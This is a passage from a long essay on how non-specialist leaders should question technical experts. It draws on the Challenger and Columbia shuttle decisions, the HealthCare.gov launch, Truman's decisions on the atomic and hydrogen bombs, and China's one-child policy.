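Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the shuttle off the launch pad. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, made each booster in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the segments. The second ring was a backup.

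The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by the lawyer William Rogers, traced the fault to the 1970s. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint bent open, although Thiokol had expected it to close, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. In 1979, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". In 1982, Marshall's managers agreed that they could not rely on the second ring once the pressure had built up. They reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but shuttle flights continued.

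By then hot gas had burned a ring on the shuttle's second flight. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. When it kept happening, engineers calculated in 1984 that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches (2.3 millimetres) of a ring, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this thin margin. In April 1985 gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in another joint, near the nozzle, and the ring failed to seal.

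NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for months, and a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing this one while his team was still working on a solution. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it was why the constraint had not come up in the readiness review.

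### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest launch until then had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). After that launch, engineers found black soot between the rings in two joints, which meant hot gas had got past the first ring.

The commission reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 5.45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall about their worries and suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought that Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme from Houston, should be told. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell Aldrich.

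A longer conference call began at 8.45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the sooty joints, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so the first ring would seal more slowly. He compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He trusted the second ring to seal only during about the first sixth of a second, before the joint had opened too far, so if the first ring was slow there might be no seal at all. Someone asked him to put a number on the danger, and he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53°F.

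Mulloy was not persuaded, because another flight had shown soot at 75°F and so cold could not be the whole explanation. NASA had no rule about joint temperature, and he objected to Thiokol's proposing one on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

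Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint again for his managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They relied partly on a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, and partly on the second ring.

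When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he had not noticed the change. His engineers had evidence that the cold was dangerous but could not prove that the seals would fail.

At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy had to report the weather because NASA's launch rules covered conditions in the recovery area, but he considered the seals a matter settled at his own level. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Lucas did not pass this on, because he was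 not in the reporting line. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters, all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that he would not have launched if he had known. He said this in hindsight, but Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor makes it believable.

### The missing flights

The managers who discussed temperature that night compared only the seven flights on which the rings had been damaged. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

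If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 ÷ 24) × (6 ÷ 23) × (5 ÷ 22) × (4 ÷ 21) = 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because anyone choosing where to divide warm flights from cold ones has already seen the results. Still, a leader could have asked for the missing flights without knowing anything about rubber.

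In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for never showing damage and temperature on one clear chart. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte used. Boisjoly had also told the commission that he had been trying since October to get more data on how rubber behaves in the cold.

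In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of 23 earlier launches to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at no less than 13 per cent at 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. For the higher figure they had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the records, and they already knew which part had failed. The lower figure is also alarming, because NASA considered 60°F good launch weather.

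### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Richard Feynman, whom Oppenheimer had once sent to make the Oak Ridge plant safer, was a member of the commission. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he describes an enormous disagreement about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. The working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

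NASA's record of 24 successful flights in a row could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right. The chance of such a run was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent, if the engineers were right, and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. Either group would therefore have expected roughly this result, although it must have felt like good evidence for the managers. NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two flights, or about one in 68.

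Some people at NASA distrusted such figures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, saying that "statistics don't count for anything". There was some reason for this distrust. The article reports that an early study gave Apollo less than a 5 per cent chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and that NASA's administrator then stopped further such work. Apollo succeeded in six of its seven attempts. But the shuttle's managers did use a probability, and theirs was far less realistic than the engineers'. A leader who had asked both groups for a figure would at least have learned that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

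### Engineers on both sides

The usual account of Challenger is that managers overruled engineers. The commission found that NASA had accepted growing risks partly because it had got away with them before. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, observes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

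The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the records and came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Many of the managers were engineers. Lund ran Thiokol's engineering department and Hardy was second in command of Marshall's. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had together approved the damaged seals, flight after flight, using tests and calculations they thought sound. Each decision made slightly worse damage acceptable and became the starting point for the next. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the people on the call were discussing a known fault that they had officially accepted many times. Boisjoly was asking them to treat it as an emergency, but he didn't have the numbers that NASA's engineers expected.

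Vaughan's account explains better than the usual one how conscientious people could approve the launch. It also fits Boisjoly's testimony, since he had been comfortable flying the seals in warmer weather. It is weaker on the last few hours. Some of Marshall's engineers had objected to the joint since the 1970s, so the acceptance was never complete, and Lovingood wanted to tell Aldrich. Mason's remark about hats makes little sense unless he expected Lund to say no as an engineer.

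On either account, technical training did not protect the people who had it. Mulloy knew the history of the joint in detail and would probably have met Rickover's standard of mastery. His knowledge gave him answers to Boisjoly's objections. A manager without it could not have argued so well about test pressures, and might have worried more that no shuttle had flown in such cold. But it took engineers to notice the danger. More engineering knowledge would have helped the leaders above Mulloy less than a way to learn that the engineers closest to the seals opposed launching.

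### Independent technical authority

Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call about whether to launch Challenger in 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission investigating the accident was concerned that NASA was downgrading safety and quality control while trying to launch more often. NASA responded by setting up a new safety office at headquarters.

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam fell from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, recalls in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that astronauts and a NASA safety official told her in 1988 that they worried about the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried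 three times to get pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. Hot air entered the wing during the return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The board that investigated the accident, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, found that engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. It also found that the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical standards, and only it could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready. One of the board's models was Naval Reactors, the office Rickover had built.

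With this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and no one would have had to choose between acting as an engineer and acting as a manager. But engineers outside the programme learn about faults largely from the engineers inside it, and they may come to accept the same faults. They also lose nothing by saying no, so a programme head may suspect them of being too cautious.

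The leader can still overrule them. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, who had a doctorate in aerospace engineering, overruled them. He argued that foam damage would endanger the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter in the space station until a rescue, and that delay would mean rushing later flights. Discovery returned safely in July. One successful flight is weak evidence that he was right, but he knew who objected and why when he decided, whereas Moore and Aldrich did not.

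### HealthCare.gov

In 2013 the leaders of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, knew much less about their system than NASA's managers had known about the seals. President Barack Obama's health reform required a marketplace where people could compare and buy insurance, and 36 states used the federal site. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, was in charge of the site. The agency's administrator, Marilyn Tavenner, was a former nurse and hospital executive.

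The site opened on 1 October 2013 and began failing within two hours. Only six people chose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2016), the health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people to find out why the site failed.

CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. But one consulting firm's technical reviews went only to technical staff, while the recommendations of another, McKinsey, went only to senior officials. The deputy head of information technology, who was the project's chief technician, said he had not known about McKinsey's findings. Nobody clearly led the whole project. Early in 2013 CMS gave that job to its chief operating officer, who already had a heavy workload, but it never formally announced the appointment, and staff recalled that "the group sort of knew".

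Reports of trouble also became so common that they stopped causing alarm, and non-technical officials could not tell which of the many problems were serious. Technical staff grew reluctant to send more reports, partly because they were busy and partly because they believed they would succeed in the end. The main contractor, CGI Federal, reported delays through the usual channels and later regretted not going straight to the administrator.

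About a month before the opening, officials asked to see the online application working, and CGI Federal showed them pictures of it. "You can't test drive a Ferrari just by looking at pictures," one technical official said. The company gave two successful live demonstrations in the following weeks, but demonstrating one part could not show whether the whole system worked. CMS never tested the system from end to end because the parts arrived too late. Four or five days before the opening, staff found that the site could handle far fewer users than planned and asked a supplier to double its computing capacity in 72 hours.

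The head of information security warned on 24 September that security testing was incomplete. The agency's chief information officer would normally have signed the authorisation to operate, but he, Tavenner and the chief operating officer decided that someone more senior should sign because the site was so prominent. Tavenner signed it on 27 September. This made it clear who was accountable, but it moved the decision from a specialist to an official who was less able to judge the risk.

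The inspector general found no sign that the agency's leaders had seriously discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required the site to open on 1 October, when in fact it required insurance cover to begin by 1 January. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the reform. The agency had opened an earlier website, for Medicare's drug benefit, three weeks late.

It would have helped if the leaders had at least known that separately built parts often fail when engineers first connect them. But the technical staff knew this and went ahead anyway. One of them described the opening as a test, to be followed by repairs. A team that included engineers from private technology firms had the site working for most users within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

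### What to ask before approving

A good first question is "Has it worked in these conditions before?", because a lay leader can understand the answer. If Moore had asked it, he would have learned that no shuttle had flown with its seals below 53°F. When the answer is no, the engineers should have to show that the new conditions are safe. The leader may need to say this aloud, since Lund did not notice that he was trying to prove that the launch was unsafe.

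Any evidence about past failures should be presented with the successes. A leader should also ask what damage or error rate the designers originally said was acceptable, and how many times anyone has relaxed that limit or waived a rule. For the O-rings, the original limit was no damage. Someone outside the programme should check the list of waivers, because the programme's own records may show a problem as closed when nobody has fixed it.

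Asking a whole meeting whether anyone disagrees is nearly useless, as Reinartz found. Leaders should instead ask who first opposed going ahead and speak to that person without their manager present. If an organisation has changed its recommendation, the leader should ask what new evidence it had. Thiokol had very little when it changed its recommendation after a half-hour break. The people who do the work and their managers should also estimate the chance of failure separately, and a large gap between the estimates is a reason to wait until someone has explained it.

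The leader of a software programme should try the finished system, or watch an ordinary user try it, under the load it will have to handle. If nobody can arrange that test, the system isn't ready. The leader should also ask which planned tests the team did not finish, whether the product is a website or an AI model.

The last questions are what would be lost by waiting and who set the date. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the chance of a catastrophic joint failure from about 13 per cent to about 2 per cent, by the statisticians' estimates. With seven people on board, that would have saved about 0.8 lives on average. Mulloy worried that a 53°F rule might hold up launches until April, but he and the engineers were discussing a launch on one cold morning.

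Leaders cannot stop a launch for every objection. Mulloy told the commission that his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich, and a programme as complicated as the shuttle could hardly work otherwise. Leaders therefore have to decide in advance which problems must be reported to them. A sensible rule would have covered the O-rings on two grounds, by requiring managers to report any fault that could kill the crew and had no backup, and any launch that the builders of a part had advised against, even if the builders later changed their minds.

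## Deciding what the technology is for and when to stop

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert and learned that the design worked. The test could not settle whether the United States should drop such a bomb on a city, or whether it should warn Japan first. Many of the scientists had views on these questions, and some felt that building the bomb gave them a right to be heard. The usual rule is that scientists say what is possible and politicians decide what to do about it. This rule is sensible, but both groups have had trouble keeping to it, partly because people can't always tell which kind of question they are discussing.

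### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the rule was too simple. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he calls a question trans-scientific if people can state it in scientific terms but cannot answer it with science. His best-known example is the effect of very low doses of radiation.

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the rate of mutation in mice. Regulators accepted a yearly dose of roughly 150 millirems, or about 0.15 roentgens, for members of the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, that amount should raise the mutation rate by 0.15 ÷ 30, or half a per cent. But nobody knew whether the effect was proportional at such low doses, and Weinberg reported that a direct test at the 95 per cent confidence level would need about 8 billion mice.

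The number is so large because small effects are hard to tell from chance. An effect half as big takes about four times as many animals to detect. By the same rule, a dose 30 times higher should need about 1/900 as many, and Weinberg puts the number for that dose at about 10 million mice. Even then, somebody would have to infer the effect on people from the results in mice.

Very rare accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers might calculate that a reactor has a one in ten million chance of a catastrophe each year, but to check this they would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Weinberg put two other kinds of question in the same category: predictions of what one person will do, such as President Kennedy's guesses about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and choices about which kinds of science are most valuable.

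These examples mix questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, made this objection. The difference matters because a leader may be able to wait for answers to the second kind, whereas no experiment will ever show how much risk a town ought to accept from a reactor.

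Weinberg thought that a scientist's main duty in such debates was to say where the science ends. He admitted that scientists find this hard, and in the American dispute over low-level radiation neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. He also thought that public argument had made American reactors safer. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet engineers had built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells because they did not consider the accident that the shells guard against credible. Weinberg closed with Laski's warning about the narrowness of experts.

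### From truth to power

The political scientist Don Price had already proposed a way to divide authority in *The Scientific Estate* (1965). According to Guston's introduction to *Between Politics and Science* (2000), Price arranged four groups along a "spectrum from truth to power". Scientists, at one end, pursue knowledge. Professionals such as engineers and doctors apply specialised knowledge under their own codes. Administrators apply more general knowledge under public rules and the close supervision of politicians. Politicians, at the other end, pursue action and power within the limits of democratic government.

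Price argued that the groups near the truth end should have the most freedom to run their own affairs and the least authority over everyone else's. Groups closer to the other end have more authority to decide and less claim to special knowledge, and the people in charge must answer to voters. He thought both sides gained from this. Today in Science History's *Don K. Price* quotes him as saying that science can criticise political power "because it claims no power itself". Physicists who use their reputation to win an argument about military targets give up some of that advantage.

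The scheme is less useful when one person does several of these jobs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant assessed the science behind the atomic bomb, supervised the programme, and then sat on the committee that discussed whom to use the bomb against.

### What Truman learned on 25 April

Harry Truman knew very little about the bomb when he became president on Roosevelt's death on 12 April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Leslie Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April and brought two papers. One of them, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), estimated that each bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. It also covered the factories, raw materials, secrecy, money and plans for using the weapon.

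The other paper, Stimson's three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), contained almost no physics. Stimson wrote that one bomb could destroy a city and that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with such weapons. He warned that a small nation might one day build them in secret and defeat a much larger one. Controlling the weapons would require international inspection of a kind no country had ever contemplated. He proposed a committee to advise on these problems.

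In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Truman could have absorbed so much, noting that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Groves's paper was 23 pages long. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson's paper was better suited to a president because it covered the matters that only a president could settle. But neither man asked Truman whether to use the bomb.

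### The Interim Committee

With Truman's approval, Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May. Its official function was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity" and then postwar policy, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). That function did not include studying whether to use the bomb at all.

Three of the eight members knew the technical work well: Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, the physicist who headed MIT. Stimson and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, were lawyers. Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and George Harrison, Stimson's deputy on the committee, came from finance, and William Clayton of the State Department had been a cotton merchant. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee.

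The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* recounts that on 31 May Lawrence suggested a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. The others feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. They settled on an attack without warning against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

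The physicists could estimate the chance of a dud. It mattered at least as much how the Japanese cabinet would react to an explosion in an uninhabited place, and knowing physics did not help them predict that.

The panel gave its written advice on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration and others wanted a military attack. The panel could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb. It ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

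Weinberg later asked scientists to make this kind of admission, but the panel made it only after answering a political question. Its judgement about demonstrations was largely a prediction about Japanese politics, though the word "technical" makes it sound like physics. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that the scientists "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". A hurried reader could easily have remembered the recommendation, with four famous names on it, and forgotten the disclaimer.

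### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In early June, Arthur Compton had told scientists at the Chicago laboratory about the Interim Committee's work, and some of them decided to offer their own advice. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired their committee, which included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. They argued in their report that if the United States bombed Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area, it would start an arms race and lose the trust it needed for international control.

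Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but could not see Stimson. Compton left it for him and objected in a covering note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. The Scientific Panel then disagreed with the report, and on 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel.

Some of the report did depend on scientific knowledge. The scientists who wrote it could judge better than most officials how soon Soviet physicists would repeat the American work, and they thought it would take only a few years. The industrialists who had built the factories gave the Interim Committee estimates of three to ten years, and the Soviet Union took four. The report's claim that bombing a city would ruin the chances of an agreement was a political forecast, and nobody can say whether a demonstration would have improved those chances.

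Szilard tried a petition next. In the final version, dated 17 July, 70 signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it through Army channels on 24 July. Groves held it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office. Truman was still in Germany and never saw it.

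Edward Teller declined to sign Leo Szilard's petition on the use of the atomic bomb. He wrote to Szilard that the accident of having worked on the bomb gave scientists no special right to a voice in how it was used. Within five years he was campaigning in Washington for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

The petition did not represent the views of all the scientists. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them in July, 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective, while 69 chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could mean anything from a harmless explosion to the destruction of a city. A president who had seen the poll would have learned that the experts disagreed, but would have learned little about what most of them wanted.

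### Whether anyone decided

Groves's target committee of scientists and Air Force officers put Kyoto on its list, but Stimson removed it. He told Truman on 24 July that destroying Japan's old capital would cause such bitterness that the Japanese might side with the Russians after the war, and Truman backed the decision. Groves, who had wanted Kyoto, was still calling it a form of interference in the 1960s. It is one of the clearest cases of a lay leader limiting the weapon's use, and Stimson needed no physics to do it.

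Historians disagree about whether Truman decided much else. Stimson wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that the United States should not use the bomb. In the traditional account, which follows his article, Truman chose the bomb over a bloody invasion. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the real aim was to intimidate the Soviet Union. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, most historians now accept Barton Bernstein's view that intimidation was a "bonus" rather than the main reason.

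Both accounts assume that Truman weighed alternatives. *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) summarises a middle position from the historian J. Samuel Walker. On this view, Truman hoped the bomb would end the war but could not be sure it would, so the military also kept planning the invasion. Officials had taken it for granted that they would use the bomb once they had it.

In his 2025 book on Truman, Wellerstein argues that Truman mistook the conversation about Kyoto for a choice between a city and a military base. Truman (1945) wrote in his journal for 25 July that he had told Stimson to aim at military objectives and not at women and children. Most scholars have read this as self-deception or as written for posterity, but Wellerstein thinks Truman meant it. Hiroshima had an army headquarters, but it was a city full of civilians.

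Truman may also have misunderstood the schedule. According to a telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July, the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. A physicist would have noticed that "tested" limited this schedule to plutonium bombs like the one tested in the desert. A uranium bomb of a different design would be ready at almost the same time as the first of these. Truman could easily have expected one bomb and then a pause of more than two weeks. The Air Force bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

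This argument has weak points. Wellerstein says in an interview (Thomas, 2026, *Q&A*) that he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the order for the attacks. But most historians assume that he did, and the records of a wartime summit are bound to have gaps. Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, describes a telegram of 30 July that asked Truman to approve a public statement about the bomb, so he knew the attack was near. He had also read in April that one bomb could destroy a city, and he could have asked what it would do to the people living around a military target.

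The events of 10 August support Wellerstein. Groves reported that another bomb would be ready within about a week, and General Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He had held the formal authority all along, but he seems to have used it only when he understood what the bomb did. He could have learned that in April from a map of the target and an estimate of the dead, without knowing any physics. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls this first argument the book's most original and provocative.

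### The hydrogen bomb

A week after Truman's order, the Scientific Panel wrote to Stimson again. Its four physicists had earlier claimed no special competence in political and military problems, but in the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* they gave their views on national security. They expected much more powerful weapons and doubted that building them could make the country safe.

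The weapon they had in mind was the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which would get most of its energy from joining light nuclei. It could in principle be as large as its designers liked. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez pressed the government to build one. A memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* gives the Atomic Energy Commission's estimate that the hydrogen bomb would destroy 100 square miles or more, over twenty times the area destroyed at Hiroshima.

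The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned that only a full test would show whether a given design worked. The bomb might also need a lot of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen made in reactors. Each neutron used to make a tritium atom could instead have made a plutonium atom, which weighs about 80 times as much, so every kilogram of tritium would mean about 80 kilograms less plutonium.

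All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who were present hoped that the United States could avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. Six said that it should never build one. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes them as saying that using it "would involve a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians". They added that if the Soviet Union developed one anyway, America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also opposed the weapon on ethical grounds, but wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it.

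The committee had expert authority on the reactors and the odds of success. Its members could also picture the slaughter of civilians better than most people, but they had no more authority than anyone else to judge whether it was justified. The argument about retaliation was partly technical, since it depended both on what atomic bombs could destroy and on what would deter Stalin.

Three of the five commissioners also opposed the bomb, including the only physicist among them, Henry Smyth. They told Truman that the commission could not settle the question. He gave it to three men, all trained as lawyers: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the defence secretary; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Lilienthal had serious doubts, but the group recommended going ahead. They met Truman on 31 January 1950 for seven minutes, by Lilienthal's account. An official who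 worked for the group recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and that when the three men said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice.

Truman was right to treat this as his decision, but he asked the wrong question when he asked whether the Russians could make a hydrogen bomb. Nobody in the United States knew how to make one, so nobody could say much about whether the Russians could. It would have been more useful to ask how much worse off the country would be if the Russians got one first. His advisers had given their answer in October, and he could have asked Teller's side to reply.

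The doubts about Teller's design proved justified. An atomic bomb would heat one end of a long container of liquid deuterium, another form of hydrogen, in the hope that fusion would spread along it. Within months, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that the design would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Further work suggested that the fusion would die out because the fuel would lose energy faster than fusion released it.

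Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way round this. In their design, radiation from an atomic bomb squeezes a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. Fusion goes much faster in compressed fuel because the nuclei collide more often. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released energy equal to about 10 million tons of TNT, some 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

Most of the opposition among the government's advisers ended with the new design, although a bomb that worked would kill just as many civilians as the committee had feared. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", whereas the earlier one had made so little technical sense that people could also argue they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. His technical doubts had evidently been supporting his moral ones. A leader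 can test for this by asking an adviser who objects on both grounds whether he would still object if the machine worked perfectly. The leader can also ask an enthusiast whether he would still want the weapon if it took ten years and used a large part of the country's plutonium.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, later defended the committee in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up quickly, while its large atomic arsenal protected it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. Both may be right, since York's plan did not depend on the Soviet Union holding back, although the committee's hope of setting an example did.

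### Song Jian and the one-child policy

In the hydrogen-bomb debate, politicians overruled scientists on a question of purpose. Thirty years later, Chinese leaders may have made the opposite mistake by letting a scientist's calculations settle a question that was mostly about values. The scientist, Song Jian, was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, and had worked on missile guidance. The American anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh tells his story in *Just One Child* (2008).

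At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song came across European work that applied control theory to populations. Back in China, he and his colleagues began with a calculation that demographers also use. They took the number of people at each age, subtracted the deaths expected in the coming year, added the expected births, and repeated this for each of the next hundred years. Song then treated the birth rate as an engineer would treat a rudder, as something the government could set to reach a chosen population.

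His projections showed that, at three children per woman, China would grow from under 1 billion people to more than 4 billion by 2080. At one child per woman, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion early in the twenty-first century and then fall steeply. His group also calculated that China's ideal population in a hundred years would be about 650 million to 700 million. On these figures, only a rapid move to one child per couple seemed adequate.

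Greenhalgh argues that the projections impressed leaders partly because they came from defence scientists, who had computers and great prestige. The government had suppressed demography and sociology since the 1950s, and the few social scientists who worked on population had little equipment. In September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

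Song's arithmetic was sound. If couples have one child, each generation is a little less than half the size of the one before. His ideal population was less sound, because it depended on judgements about diet, water and living standards. Families also do not respond to control as a rudder does, and many farmers relied on sons to support them in old age. Liang Zhongtang, a population researcher, raised this and the problem of ageing at a conference in Chengdu in December 1979 and proposed a limit of two well-spaced children. The state enforced the one-child limit instead, with fines and often with force, and doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone.

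Other scholars, including Liang himself, think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. Senior politicians were already promoting one-child families in 1979, and by the time newspapers published Song's projections early in 1980, several provinces had begun to reward couples who stopped at one child. Deng Xiaoping had set targets for income per head, which were easier to reach with a smaller population. The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Yong Cai pointed out in 2015 that most of the fall in China's birth rate came before the policy, when it fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade.

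The dates make it unlikely that Song gave the leaders the idea, but he may have made it harder to oppose. A politician who thought the policy cruel could argue with another politician's preference, but had little to say against a computer forecast of 4 billion people. Song had real technical knowledge, but it gave him no basis for deciding how many children people should be allowed to have.

### Using experts without handing them the decision

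Scientists should still speak up about what a technology is for. Fermi and Rabi told the government that it could probably detect another country's hydrogen-bomb test with existing instruments, so a pledge not to build the bomb would be partly checkable even without inspectors. A diplomat could not have worked that out alone. But Fermi's standing as a physicist gave him no more authority than Acheson on whether to trust the Soviet Union with such a pledge.

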